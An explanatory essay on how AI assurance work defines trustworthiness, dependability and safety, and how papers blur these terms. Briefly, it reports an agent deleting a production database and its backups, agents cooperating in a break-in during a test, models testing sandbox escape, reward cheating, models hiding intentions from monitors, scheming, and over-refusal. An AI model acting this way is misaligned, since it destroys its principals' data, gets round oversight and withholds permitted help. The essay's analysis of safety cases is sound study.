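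Wing writes that after two decades of research, "trustworthy" had come to cover reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI systems she adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explanations that people can understand, and ethical collection and use of data. She leaves the list open for properties "yet to be identified".

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) reproduces these requirements. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

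The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define trustworthiness differently. Their technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition applies to information technology in general, so it covers a payroll program as well as a chatbot. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the specification as current but under review.

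The table sorts the items by whether they belong to the 2004 taxonomy.

| Source | Dependability or security attributes | Partial overlap | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | Technical robustness and safety | Privacy and data governance; accountability | Human agency and oversight; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being |
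| NIST (2023) | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Privacy-enhanced; accountable | Transparent; explainable and interpretable; fair, with harmful bias managed |
| ISO/IEC (2022) | Any that stakeholders expect | Any that stakeholders expect | Any that stakeholders expect |

NIST lists "accountable and transparent" as a single characteristic, which the table splits because only accountability overlaps with the engineers' vocabulary.

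Privacy overlaps with confidentiality but is broader. Suppose a supermarket uses a model to infer from a customer's shopping that she is pregnant, then sends her advertisements for prams. Nobody has seen her records without permission, so they have stayed confidential, but many people would say the supermarket had invaded her privacy.

Accountability has at least two meanings within ISO's documents. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, which compiles definitions from several standards, includes one by which accountability ensures that an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to it. A note to another definition describes accountability as being accountable to someone else for something. The first meaning is a matter of security, as in Avižienis and colleagues' definition, and the second is a relation between people or organisations. A bank may be able to use its logs to trace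 the approval of a discriminatory lending model to a particular manager, even though nobody asks the manager to explain the decision.

### When expectations are low

The ISO/IEC definition depends on expectations, which can be low. A translation app that mistranslates 30 per cent of sentences is not trustworthy if its users expect it to mistranslate at most 10 per cent. If a year later they have come to expect 35 per cent, and can verify that the app does no worse than that, the same app counts as trustworthy without having improved.

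Someone who wants only the gist of a menu, and knows the app makes mistakes, may be right to rely on it for that. The same model can be trustworthy for menus but not for medical instructions, which fits Jacovi and colleagues' view that people always trust a system to do something in particular. Shortening the claim to "the app is trustworthy" causes trouble because it leaves out the low expectation.

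The engineers' definitions partly share this problem, since a customer can write weak requirements or accept frequent failures. But a written requirement stays the same until someone changes it, and an assessor can see the change, whereas expectations can fall without anyone deciding to lower them. Expectations can also be too high. If users expect a chatbot never to make a mistake, no chatbot can be trustworthy for them, however good it is.

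One possible defence of the ISO/IEC definition is that "stakeholders" include more people than the users. A patient whose doctor uses the translation app is also a stakeholder, and probably expects far fewer mistakes. Including such people raises the standard, but their expectations can conflict. A landlord may expect a tenant-screening model to reject anybody who might miss a payment, while applicants expect it to give people with an irregular income a chance. The definition does not settle whose expectation should prevail. ISO/IEC gives the document the modest purpose of providing common terms so that stakeholders can judge for themselves whether a product meets their expectations.

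### What can anyone verify?

Requiring that people be able to verify a claim excludes some systems that meet the definition on page 2 of *Trust in Cyberspace*, such as the town's undocumented traffic-light controller if nobody can examine it. This requirement also limits which expectations count. A passenger may expect a self-driving car to kill nobody in a billion hours, but Littlewood and Strigini's calculations show that testing alone could not verify this in any feasible time.

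Wing looks for stronger evidence in formal verification, or mathematical proof. For a learned model she writes the problem as

D, M ⊨ P

where M is the model, P is the property and D stands for assumptions about the data. The formula means that M has property P provided that D holds. D has to describe data that the model has not yet met. For example, an employer who wants a recruiting model to be fair to next year's applicants needs to state how they may differ from this year's. If the statement is wrong, the proof says nothing about the people who actually apply. Wing suggests checking D by separate statistical methods, or starting from a description simple enough for people to inspect.

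P can be just as difficult. Researchers have mathematical definitions for some kinds of robustness, fairness and privacy, but Wing notes that transparency and ethics have none and may never have one. Even robustness depends on the task. A vision model that finds cars on the road should still recognise a car with a dented door. A model that inspects new cars at the factory should react to the dent, so the insensitivity to dents that makes the road model robust would make the inspection model fail.

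### Can the qualities be added up?

*A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) states that trustworthiness has no generally accepted definition. It uses the word as a collective term for whatever set of aspects a project chooses, including safety, security, privacy, usability and legal compliance. It adds that these aspects can conflict, so developers have to balance them.

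A single score for trustworthiness hides this balancing. Suppose a hospital is comparing two models that sort emergency patients, and rates each model out of ten for safety and for fairness. Model A gets 9 for safety and 5 for fairness, and model B gets 7 for each, so both total 14. A wins by 23 to 21 if safety counts double, but B wins by 21 to 19 if fairness does. Measuring the models can't determine which weights the hospital should use.

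Some conflicts arise within one quality. Wing mentions that reasonable notions of fairness can be incompatible. *Statistical parity*, for instance, requires a model to select the same proportion of each group, while *individual fairness* requires it to treat similar people similarly. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 60 in one group and 30 in the other are qualified. If the model invites exactly the qualified applicants to interview, it selects 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. If it invites 45 from each, it turns away 15 qualified people from the first group and invites 15 unqualified people from the second. With these applicants, a model could satisfy both notions only if being qualified made no difference to anyone's chance of an interview. Someone therefore has to choose a notion of fairness before anyone can check whether a model is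 fair.

Putzer and Wozniak nevertheless propose a one-dimensional "Trustworthiness Performance Level". They attach it to requirements, so it can work like the integrity levels in safety standards, which set how rigorously developers must implement a particular requirement. If it were used to grade the whole system, it would have the same defect as the hospital's totals.

A hospital could instead set a minimum for each quality. With a minimum of 6, model A fails on fairness, however safe it is. The EU expert group takes this approach to some rights in its guidelines. According to Laux and colleagues, the group regards human dignity as absolute, so developers should not proceed with a system that would violate it, whatever the gain in accuracy or convenience. Someone still has to choose the minimums, but they prevent a high score on one quality from hiding a bad failure on another.

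### Is transparency a quality or a kind of evidence?

Both the EU expert group and NIST list transparency alongside safety, but transparency concerns what people can know about a system rather than how it behaves. Suppose two banks use the same model to decide on loans, and only one publishes how the model works and how often it makes mistakes. The two banks make the same decisions and the same mistakes, so if trustworthiness means doing what is required, the model is equally trustworthy at both, although the first bank's customers have more evidence about it.

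Transparency can show that a system deserves less trust. For example, a bank could publish an easily understood rule that halves the credit limit of everyone from a certain neighbourhood. An assessor who awards points for transparency, and then uses the published information to award points for safety and fairness, counts the same disclosure twice.

But transparency can also be part of the service. If the bank has to give rejected applicants a reason, a model that gives none fails to deliver correct service, even if every decision is right. Laux and colleagues describe transparency as a procedural requirement that helps people without technical expertise hold a system to account, whereas technical robustness concerns outcomes. Besides providing evidence about the bank's average performance, an explanation can help an applicant get a mistake in her own case corrected, such as the bank's use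 of an old address.

Transparency does not necessarily make people trust a system. Laux and colleagues cite the annual reports to the British Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. The reports were meant to show that research was trustworthy, but they seem only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies. Some of that mistrust may have been deserved, so the example does not justify secrecy.

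### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by their level of risk, equates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They base this on the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. In 2020, the Commission had said that lack of trust was holding back the use of AI in Europe and that regulation should create an "ecosystem of trust". The proposal banned practices with unacceptable risks and required the remaining risks of *high-risk* systems to be acceptable. To ensure that these systems were highly trustworthy, it also required a *conformity assessment*, a check against the law's requirements, before they went on sale.

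A system can pose an acceptable risk without being trustworthy. A free horoscope app poses almost no risk, but nobody should trust its predictions. Laux and colleagues mainly object to who decides whether a risk is acceptable, which was also the issue in the earlier case of the warehouse robot. Under the proposal, developers would make most of these judgements themselves, although they profit from selling the system. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors, but none for the people an AI system makes decisions about.

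They also doubt that the law would produce the trust it is meant to produce. In surveys, people who trust the institutions managing a risk tend to find the risk more acceptable, but it is unclear which leads to which. If trust leads to acceptance, people have to trust the AI Act before it can reassure them, but if acceptance of the technology comes first, what matters is how AI systems actually treat people.

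Defenders of the Act can reply that a law needs something officials can check. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, read the Act as adopted in 2024 as turning the expert group's principles into requirements on such matters as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. On their reading, a system counts as trustworthy in a given use if it continues to meet those requirements. They call correct functioning a "regulatory proxy" for trustworthiness. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* similarly describes risk as the basis for proxies of trustworthiness, including the CE mark that high-risk systems carry to show conformity with the Act. A proxy can be useful without guaranteeing trustworthiness, just as a hygiene certificate on a restaurant's door helps diners but doesn't guarantee that the kitchen was clean today.

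The proxy also has to serve aims besides trustworthiness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) describe the proposal as seeking "trustworthy" AI with a proportionate regulatory burden. Compliance costs matter to developers and perhaps to the economy, but being expensive doesn't make a safeguard less relevant to whether a system deserves trust.

Laux and colleagues also object to dividing systems sharply into trustworthy and untrustworthy before they go on sale. They think developers and institutions have to maintain trustworthiness through continuing checks and communication. The adopted Act partly provides for this. It requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use, and it can require a new assessment after a substantial modification that nobody foresaw in the original one.

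Ferrario and Hatherley point out that smaller changes can still mislead users. Suppose an update makes the hospital's triage model better overall but worse at judging children. If the change stays within the limits of the original assessment, the system remains compliant, but a nurse who has learned to rely on it for children now relies on it too much. They propose recording a *trustworthiness profile* with several dimensions and telling users only about changes above a set threshold, because reporting every change would overload them.

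### The case for a wide definition

People can have good reason to distrust a system that works exactly as its owner intended. Laux and colleagues mention several systems that drew widespread criticism and that authorities stopped using, including a Dutch one for predicting welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods. In a simpler, hypothetical case, a model wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest households, as its specification allows. The agency uses it in a poor district with 10,000 honest households but not in a rich district of the same size. About 100 honest households in the poor district face an investigation, and none in the rich one. The model has kept to its permitted error rate, but families in the poor district can reasonably say that the agency's system does not deserve their trust.

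A dependability engineer could answer that the specification was wrong. If the system's function includes treating districts equally, the investigations are a failure in the ordinary sense, and the narrow definition needs no extra item for fairness. This answer usefully requires someone to state what equal treatment means and how to measure it. But someone must first think of fairness and want it in the specification, and the agency may have no interest in adding it. A published list that includes fairness gives outsiders a basis for demanding it.

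The wide definition has a drawback too, because it covers so many qualities that people can mistake evidence of one for evidence of all. A supplier may call its fraud model trustworthy based on a security audit, while a resident takes the word to mean that the model is fair. The supplier can prevent this misunderstanding by naming the quality it tested, but then the word "trustworthy" adds little.

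People may distrust a system even if it treats them fairly. Laux and colleagues draw on the philosopher Naomi Scheman, who argues that groups with a history of discrimination can rationally distrust credentials that other people accept. If residents remember that an agency wrongly called its last system fair, they have little reason to believe a new certificate from the same agency. Even if the new system deserves their trust, they lack reliable evidence that it does. Adding another requirement to the list would not supply that evidence, but an audit by a body the residents helped to choose might.

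## How do AI assurance papers blur the terms, and what does that do to their arguments?

An argument that a system is safe can fail even if all its evidence is true, because a word may change meaning between the evidence and the conclusion. Suppose a supplier shows that a diagnostic model resists attempts to fool it, and therefore calls it "safe". A hospital buys the model, taking "safe" to mean that it will not harm patients, but the supplier has evidence only of its robustness. Papers on AI assurance often blur terms in similar ways, although some define their terms clearly enough for a careful reader to correct the confusion.

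### Claims, arguments and evidence

An *assurance case* is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system. An assurance case whose top claim concerns safety is a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context".

*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) outlines the history of assurance cases in Britain. Before the mid-1970s, safety law consisted of detailed rules, which legislators added after accidents. An Act of 1974 set a general goal instead, so companies needed evidence that they had met it. In 1988 an accident on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and after the official inquiry offshore operators had to submit safety cases. Each operator must show that it has identified the hazards that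 could cause a major accident and has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

A claim might be that a hospital's passenger lift will not fall if its cable breaks. The evidence might be a test in which the emergency brake stopped a fully loaded lift. The argument is the set of reasons why the test supports the claim, which might include that the brake works without the cable and that the lift will not move if it is overloaded.

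The claim covers one property (not falling), one system (this lift, with its brake) and one setting (loads up to the permitted maximum). If any of these changes, the evidence may no longer apply. The brake test does not show that the doors will not trap a child's hand, that a lift with an older brake would stop, or that this lift would work outdoors on a building site.

Stroud quotes an international standard that defines an argument as *valid* if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion, and *sound* if the premises are also true. An argument is invalid if a term changes meaning partway through. Checking each piece of evidence will not reveal the change, because the evidence may be correct.

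Some frameworks put more than one property in the top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that US Department of Defense projects show that a system "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". This claim combines effectiveness with acceptable risk, which the standard allows. The case then has to split the claim and support each part separately. Otherwise, a rescue drone's success in finding every survivor could distract reviewers from weak evidence that it will not fall on people.

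### Robustness called safety

In one kind of blurring, an author gives a single attribute the name of something broader. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, observed that machine-learning papers often use "safety" loosely for the "dependability of algorithms against adversaries", which is closer to robustness. For example, a paper might call a road-sign detector safe because it still recognises signs that someone has altered. A car maker could then reason as follows:

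1. The detector is safe.
2. A car with safe components may drive in the city.
3. A car with this detector, whose other components are also safe, may drive in the city.

The first statement is true if "safe" means the detector resists altered signs. The second is plausible only if "safe" means the components, as installed in this car, will not contribute to serious accidents. No single meaning makes both statements true, so the conclusion does not follow. For example, the detector might resist every altered sign but recognise ordinary ones too late for the car to stop.

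A definition can also leave out an attribute that readers expect. In a tutorial on trustworthy AI, Singh, Vatsa and Ratha (2021) define dependable AI as "reliable, verifiable, explainable, and secure". This omits safety, which the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues includes in dependability. The dosing program in an earlier example could meet all four conditions and still give children ten times the correct dose. Engineers could verify it against its faulty specification, explain every dose and keep intruders out without correcting the error.

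### Safety as a name for everything

Other authors use "safety" for nearly everything people want from an AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the AI community uses it as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, researchers from NVIDIA and Lakera give the word two meanings within a few paragraphs. They first separate safety, which concerns undesirable behaviour such as bias and invented facts, from security, which concerns attacks and misuse. They then call safety "the umbrella system property" and include security in it. Finally, they say they will use the two terms "interchangeably" for the rest of the paper because failures of either kind can harm users.

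The shared consequence is a good reason to analyse safety and security together, but evidence about one cannot replace evidence about the other. The researchers released records of 10,796 runs of an AI research assistant, divided into a security part and a safety part. The security part records attacks on the agent. The safety part mostly records attempts to make it produce harmful content, which are also attacks. According to the paper, only 400 of the runs are benign. The data can therefore support claims about how the agent responds to attackers, but it offers much less support for claims about harm without an attacker, such as the coordination errors that the researchers' own definition of safety covers.

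The damage is limited because the researchers label their experiments clearly enough for anyone to see what they tested. But a manager who reads only that the agent passed its safety tests would probably expect those tests to include more ordinary use.

Merging the terms can also make one property look like evidence of another. In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) distinguish between protecting an AI system from attack and preventing the harm it may do. Yet they suggest that a safe and responsible model probably has "some semblance of security", because its developers care about doing the right thing. Good intentions may well lead developers to work on both safety and security, but they are weak evidence that a model is secure, because the two require different work. For example, a company could train a model to refuse dangerous requests and still leave its parameters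 on a server with a default password.

### A model's property claimed for the system

Mohseni and colleagues apply "safety" to the whole system and "dependability" to a unit such as a learned model. They define a model's dependability as its "ability to minimize test-time prediction error". In the 2004 taxonomy, dependability applies to systems of any size and includes safety.

The prediction error of a model h is the probability that it gives the wrong label:

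R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y]

Here x is an input and y is its correct label, both drawn at random from the conditions of use. Nobody knows the exact mix of inputs a model will meet, so researchers estimate R(h) by the share of wrong answers on a test set. This estimate gives every mistake the same weight. If one pedestrian detector mistakes shop-window dummies for people in two of 100 images, and another misses children in two of 100, both have an error of 2 per cent. The formula also leaves out the rest of the car, so better brakes do not lower R(h). Nor does it count response time, so a detector that takes three seconds to answer scores as well as a fast one that gives the same answers.

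Mohseni and colleagues state that their survey concerns algorithms rather than the safety of a whole system, and that dependable models are required for safety. They do not claim that a model with low error is enough to make a system safe, so their definition of "dependable" does not undermine their argument. It could still mislead readers. An engineer who reads that a car contains a "dependable" perception model may conclude that the model's failures are acceptably rare and mild for that car, when the survey's definition requires only that the model give few wrong answers.

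Bloomfield and Rushby compare much of the discussion of AI assurance to checking the quality of the metal in an aircraft part. Good metal is necessary, but it does not show that the part is strong enough for its place in a particular aircraft. Good development practice and test scores are similar general evidence about a model.

An incident in Stroud's slides illustrates the difference. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups with one command. Asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The model would have passed a test of whether it could state the rules, but the company needed evidence that no single command from the agent could destroy both the data and the backups, which is a claim about the whole system. Restricting the agent's permissions could have made that claim true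 even if the model broke every rule.

### Trust in place of trustworthiness

Some papers use "trust" for the qualities that would justify it. Singh and colleagues title a section "Building Trusted/Trustworthy AI Systems", although a system can be trusted without being trustworthy, or the reverse. Despite its title, *Building Trust* is mostly about the security and safety of publicly available models. Its recommendations could make models more trustworthy without changing how much anyone trusts them.

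Confusing trust with trustworthiness does little harm in a title, but in an assurance case it would lead people to present the wrong evidence, such as a survey in which 90 per cent of nurses say they trust a triage model.

The NVIDIA and Lakera researchers include evidence for trustworthiness in their definition of it. They define trustworthiness as a system's ability to behave reliably under real-world conditions, "combining safety, security, and assurance practices", and their examples of these practices include testing and auditability. If testing is part of trustworthiness, then the claim that testing a system makes it more trustworthy is partly true by definition, even if the system fails the tests. An assessor can avoid this circularity by defining trustworthiness in terms of the system's behaviour and citing the tests as evidence.

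### Is the hierarchy upside down?

Bloomfield and Rushby see a general pattern behind these differences. In dependability engineering, dependability is the overall goal, trustworthiness is a synonym for it, and safety is one part of it. They observe that AI writing tends to use "safety" for "the generally required property" and "trustworthiness" for the means of achieving and assuring it.

The reversal can make a sensible statement look absurd. An AI researcher might write that a model is trustworthy but not yet safe, meaning that its developers have trained and tested it well but it still causes harm. A dependability engineer would take this to mean that the model deserves trust in general but may cause a catastrophe.

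Bloomfield and Rushby's word "tends" is important because AI writing has no single hierarchy of terms. The American and European lists discussed earlier make safety one part of trustworthiness. The NVIDIA and Lakera researchers do the same in their opening definitions, but later make safety the broader category. So swapping the two words is not enough to translate AI papers into engineering terms, and a reader has to check each paper's definitions.

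### Two perspectives on a learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby also use "dependability" and "trustworthiness" to name two approaches to assurance. From the *dependability perspective*, engineers assume little about a learned component and rely on other parts of the system to keep its failures from causing harm. From the *trustworthiness perspective*, developers train, test and restrict the component until they can claim that it behaves well by itself. The two are ends of a spectrum, and a system's place on it depends on how much its assurance case relies on the component's good behaviour.

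Suppose a chatbot is allowed to answer at most one in 10,000 dangerous requests. The model alone answers one in 100, and a separate filter misses one in 1,000 dangerous answers.

| Credit in the assurance case | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|
| For the filter only, assuming that the model answers every request | 1 in 1,000 |
| For the model only | 1 in 100 |
| For both, if their failures are independent | 1 in 100,000 |
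| For both, if the filter misses 1 in 20 of the answers that the model wrongly gives | 1 in 2,000 |

The case meets the limit here only by taking credit for both ends of the spectrum, and only if the filter works as well on the model's actual failures as on dangerous answers in general. The last row shows the result if a disguised request that gets past the model also tends to get past the filter. The case would therefore need a test of the filter on the answers the model actually gives.

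The main argument for the dependability end is that nobody has to understand the model. Engineers have used similar methods for years to include bought-in software of uncertain quality in critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise safety frameworks that attack a model to find problems and then adjust the same model to correct them, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. An independent check can still work if the adjustment fails.

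The approach needs something that can do the checking. Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers of guards. Each guard that uses AI has a simpler guard of its own, and the last guard is conventional software that engineers can examine fully. This is plausible for a drone, because conventional software can calculate whether it is leaving a permitted area. It is less clear what the last guard would calculate for a chatbot whose answers are dangerous because of what they mean.

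That difficulty is the best argument for the trustworthiness end, because if nothing outside a model can judge its answers reliably, improving the model may be the most effective measure available. Bloomfield and Rushby object that people who take this approach often fail to assess potential harms realistically, or to ask how much confidence they need. This criticizes how people apply the approach, and developers could address it by analysing hazards before they train the model.

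### Repairing a claim about refusals

Consider the sentence "The model is safe because it refused 99 per cent of harmful requests in testing." Suppose the model runs a chatbot on the website of a company that sells cleaning products. Testers sent it 1,000 harmful requests, such as requests for help in poisoning someone, and it refused 990. The sentence runs together at least five claims:

| Claim | What the 99 per cent supports | Missing evidence |
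|---|---|---|
| *Reliability:* the chatbot answers legitimate questions correctly and refuses harmful ones | An estimate of the refusal rate for harmful requests like those in the test | Results for legitimate questions, and for repeated attempts |
| *Robustness to attack:* it keeps refusing when people try to get round its refusals | Very little, if the testers used a fixed list | Tests by skilled attackers who can adapt, with their time and access stated |
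| *Security:* nobody can read, alter or block the system without permission | Nothing | An analysis of likely attackers, checks of access controls, and attempts to break in |
| *System safety:* using the chatbot on this website does not cause unacceptable harm | One number for one hazard | A search for other hazards, and estimates of how often each causes harm and how badly |
| *Justified reliance:* the company has good reason to run it without a person checking the answers | Part of the reason | Support for the other claims, and a plan for noticing and correcting mistakes |

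Even the estimate for harmful requests is uncertain. If the 1,000 requests were a random sample and the testers judged every answer correctly, the model's failure rate is probably between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. If the testers wrote the requests themselves, the sample may not resemble what customers send, so this range means little.

A high refusal rate is also easy to achieve, since a model that refuses everything scores 100 per cent. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the chatbot also refuses 5 per cent of legitimate requests, then out of 100,000 requests it refuses 99 harmful ones and 4,995 legitimate ones. In that case, 98 per cent of its refusals are mistakes. The company would not learn this from a test of only harmful requests.

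An attacker can keep trying new wordings to find the 1 per cent, so the test's average does not limit how often attacks succeed. The test found ten requests that work, so the company should check whether other people could easily find them.

The security claim is about different parts of the system. A chatbot that refuses every request for a poison could still show one customer another's address if it can read both customers' records and the website does not check who is asking.

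The most serious hazard may come from an innocent question. Suppose a customer asks whether it is safe to mix two of the company's cleaning products, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. The fumes could injure a whole family, but a test of refusals would never include the question because it isn't a harmful request. Engineers could find this hazard by studying how people use the products. They might then have the chatbot answer questions about mixing with a fixed warning written by a chemist.

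The model's developer usually cannot do this work for every customer. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. The first five include describing the environment, identifying hazards and setting safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby assign these five to whoever builds the application, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where people will use it. They also recommend asking what general claims about a model would help application builders most. The refusal rate could be one such claim if the developer stated it narrowly: "This version of the model, with these instructions, refused 990 of these 1,000 requests."

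Whether the company is justified in relying on the model is a separate question. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows that similar average accuracy can hide differences in how individual items are classified. The study used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 topics. Eight reasonable setups of the model agreed with human coders on between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent of the questions, but 24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels from different setups. Two government departments could therefore report the same accuracy and classify many questions differently.

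Agreement between setups did not prove that a label was correct either. On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. A rule that sent outputs to a person when the model's score was too low selected 0.9 per cent of outputs in one setup and 41 per cent in another. But the five most common topics were the same in every setup, although the top two sometimes swapped places.

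Yorke therefore treats stability, correctness and the robustness of the final conclusion as separate matters. A department might be justified in using the model to find the five main topics but not to decide which minister should answer a particular question. The human labels may also contain mistakes. The study covers one model and one task, so its percentages will not carry over to a chatbot, but the same problem could occur there. If the cleaning company changed its chatbot's instructions, the chatbot might still refuse 990 of the 1,000 requests but answer a different and more dangerous ten.

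### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI described as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and accepted that the cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

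The proposal came after the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test rather than in a product, so it deals with a setting that a safety case for a released chatbot would miss. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training") that the documents should cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring. Alignment training changes the model, while containment and monitoring are part of the system around it. All three could support one top claim, for example that the agents in a particular training run will not cause unacceptable harm outside their sandbox.

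Each part needs its own evidence:

- *Alignment training:* OpenAI plans to find and repair flawed training tasks that let a model earn rewards by cheating. A record of repairs supports a claim that training encourages less cheating, but not that a model that does cheat will stay inside the sandbox.
- *Containment:* In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, the company describes having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. Failed attempts are evidence that the barriers hold against those models. A training run may produce a stronger one, so the case also needs a reason to expect that the barriers will hold against it.
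- *Monitoring:* The guidelines ask for monitors that catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour. Tests on known kinds provide little evidence about new ones, and the agents' cooperation in July was hardly routine.

The case would also have to account for dependencies between its parts. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat in its reasoning. If training taught a model to hide such intentions, an alignment problem would also weaken the monitoring, so nobody could multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent.

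The rules for reviewing a case are among the proposal's strengths. Under the proposal, another member of the team has to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and those running the training must reply. This resembles the use of *defeaters* in Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, in which reviewers record specific reasons why a claim might be false and the case must include a response to each. Each senior reviewer can veto a run, so a weak argument has to convince several people rather than one, though the veto is not itself evidence of safety. OpenAI would also need a plan for pausing training if a new problem, such as a software vulnerability, invalidated the case.

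OpenAI's November post is more explicit about the setting. The company judges its protections separately for research, internal use and public release. During research it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. As a model gains wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the assurance case takes more credit for the model at later stages. This makes sense only if the evidence about the model also improves, because a sandbox that kept it off the internet provides no protection once customers use it online.

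The term "safety case" can blur too. In September, safety cases were a goal OpenAI's documents might one day reach. In November, the company wrote that it had introduced "new processes such as safety cases". OpenAI may have made rapid progress, or it may now use the name for documents it would earlier have called a step towards safety cases. Readers can tell which is true only by examining the cases. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether the September proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

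A narrower example is Google DeepMind's safety case about *scheming*, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective that the model's developer did not intend. As Stroud presents it, the case concerns stealth and situational awareness, and outside reviewers have called it a "scheming inability" case. Its top claim is clear because it covers only one hazard. Even a perfect argument for that claim would not show that the model is safe in general, since a model that cannot scheme can still make a fatal mistake. The claim also needs new evidence for each more capable model, which may have abilities that earlier models lacked.

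### Would standard terms help?

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for clearer common terminology as part of an agenda for AI security. It reports that "AI security" can mean either the protection of AI systems from cyberattacks or the effects of advanced AI on national security. "Alignment" can mean alignment with one user's wishes or with society's values, and "control" can mean steering AI in general or a specific set of safeguards. The experts consulted for the paper ranked a standard taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness but did not place it among the ten most important priorities. Several authors work for companies that could profit from parts of the agenda, but their disclosure does not list the terminology work among those parts.

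They propose workshops for different research communities, a review of ambiguous terms in AI laws, large surveys of how people use the words, and a glossary that records competing definitions and changes with usage. There seems to be no published count of how often AI papers use "safety", "dependability" or "trustworthiness" in each sense. Sun and colleagues' review of 896 papers comes closest, but it concerns the words "model" and "system". The examples in this section show that blurring occurs in work by large companies and university researchers, but not how common it is. A survey could identify which confusions matter most before anyone tries to correct them.

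One proposal is to test whether new definitions help people understand. This is sensible because even a precise definition can fail to do so. For example, researchers could show two groups of officials the sentence "the model passed its safety tests", give only one group a glossary, and ask both whether the tests included attacks. If both groups gave the same wrong answers, the glossary or the sentence would need rewriting.

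Gekker and colleagues warn against standardising terms too early, partly because some disagreements are about substance. The argument Khlaaf raised over whether alignment belongs to safety is partly about how capable systems cause harm. Engineers would still disagree about which hazards to look for even if a committee voted on a definition.

Teams that share a vocabulary can also fail to coordinate. Kapusta and colleagues say that inconsistent vocabularies make it harder for separate teams to assess AI systems. In their example, a security team tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither asks whether someone could use a misleading image to make the robot move dangerously. The teams could agree on every definition and still leave this gap. Closing it requires someone to start from the harmful movement and trace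 all its possible causes. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend system-level assurance cases, which would require this analysis, as a supplement to the "model cards" in which developers describe their models.

One objection to any standard is that each field may define its words as it likes, if it does so openly. Machine-learning researchers do not have to follow a taxonomy from 2004, and Mohseni and colleagues say exactly what they mean by dependability. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, whose field, they note, treats "trustworthiness" as a synonym for dependability, use the word for the approach they contrast with their own. They explain this in a footnote, and it does not weaken their argument.

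The objection is right about definitions, but an author also has to keep to them. A reader can check this by replacing the word with its definition wherever it appears. "Dependable models are required for safety" becomes "models with few prediction errors are required for safety", which is still a reasonable claim for a car's perception system. But if "safe" means "refused 99 per cent of harmful requests in testing", then "the model is safe, so the company can put it on its website" becomes "the model refused 99 per cent of harmful requests in testing, so the company can put it on its website", which is clearly missing steps between the test result and the conclusion.

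Stating a definition openly helps only the people who read it. A buyer may see "safe" in an advertisement, and an official may copy it into a contract, without opening the paper that defines it. Authors who give a common word an unusual meaning can reduce the risk of misreading by putting the narrower description in the title and the main result. For example, "refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests" is longer than "safe" but keeps its meaning when quoted elsewhere.
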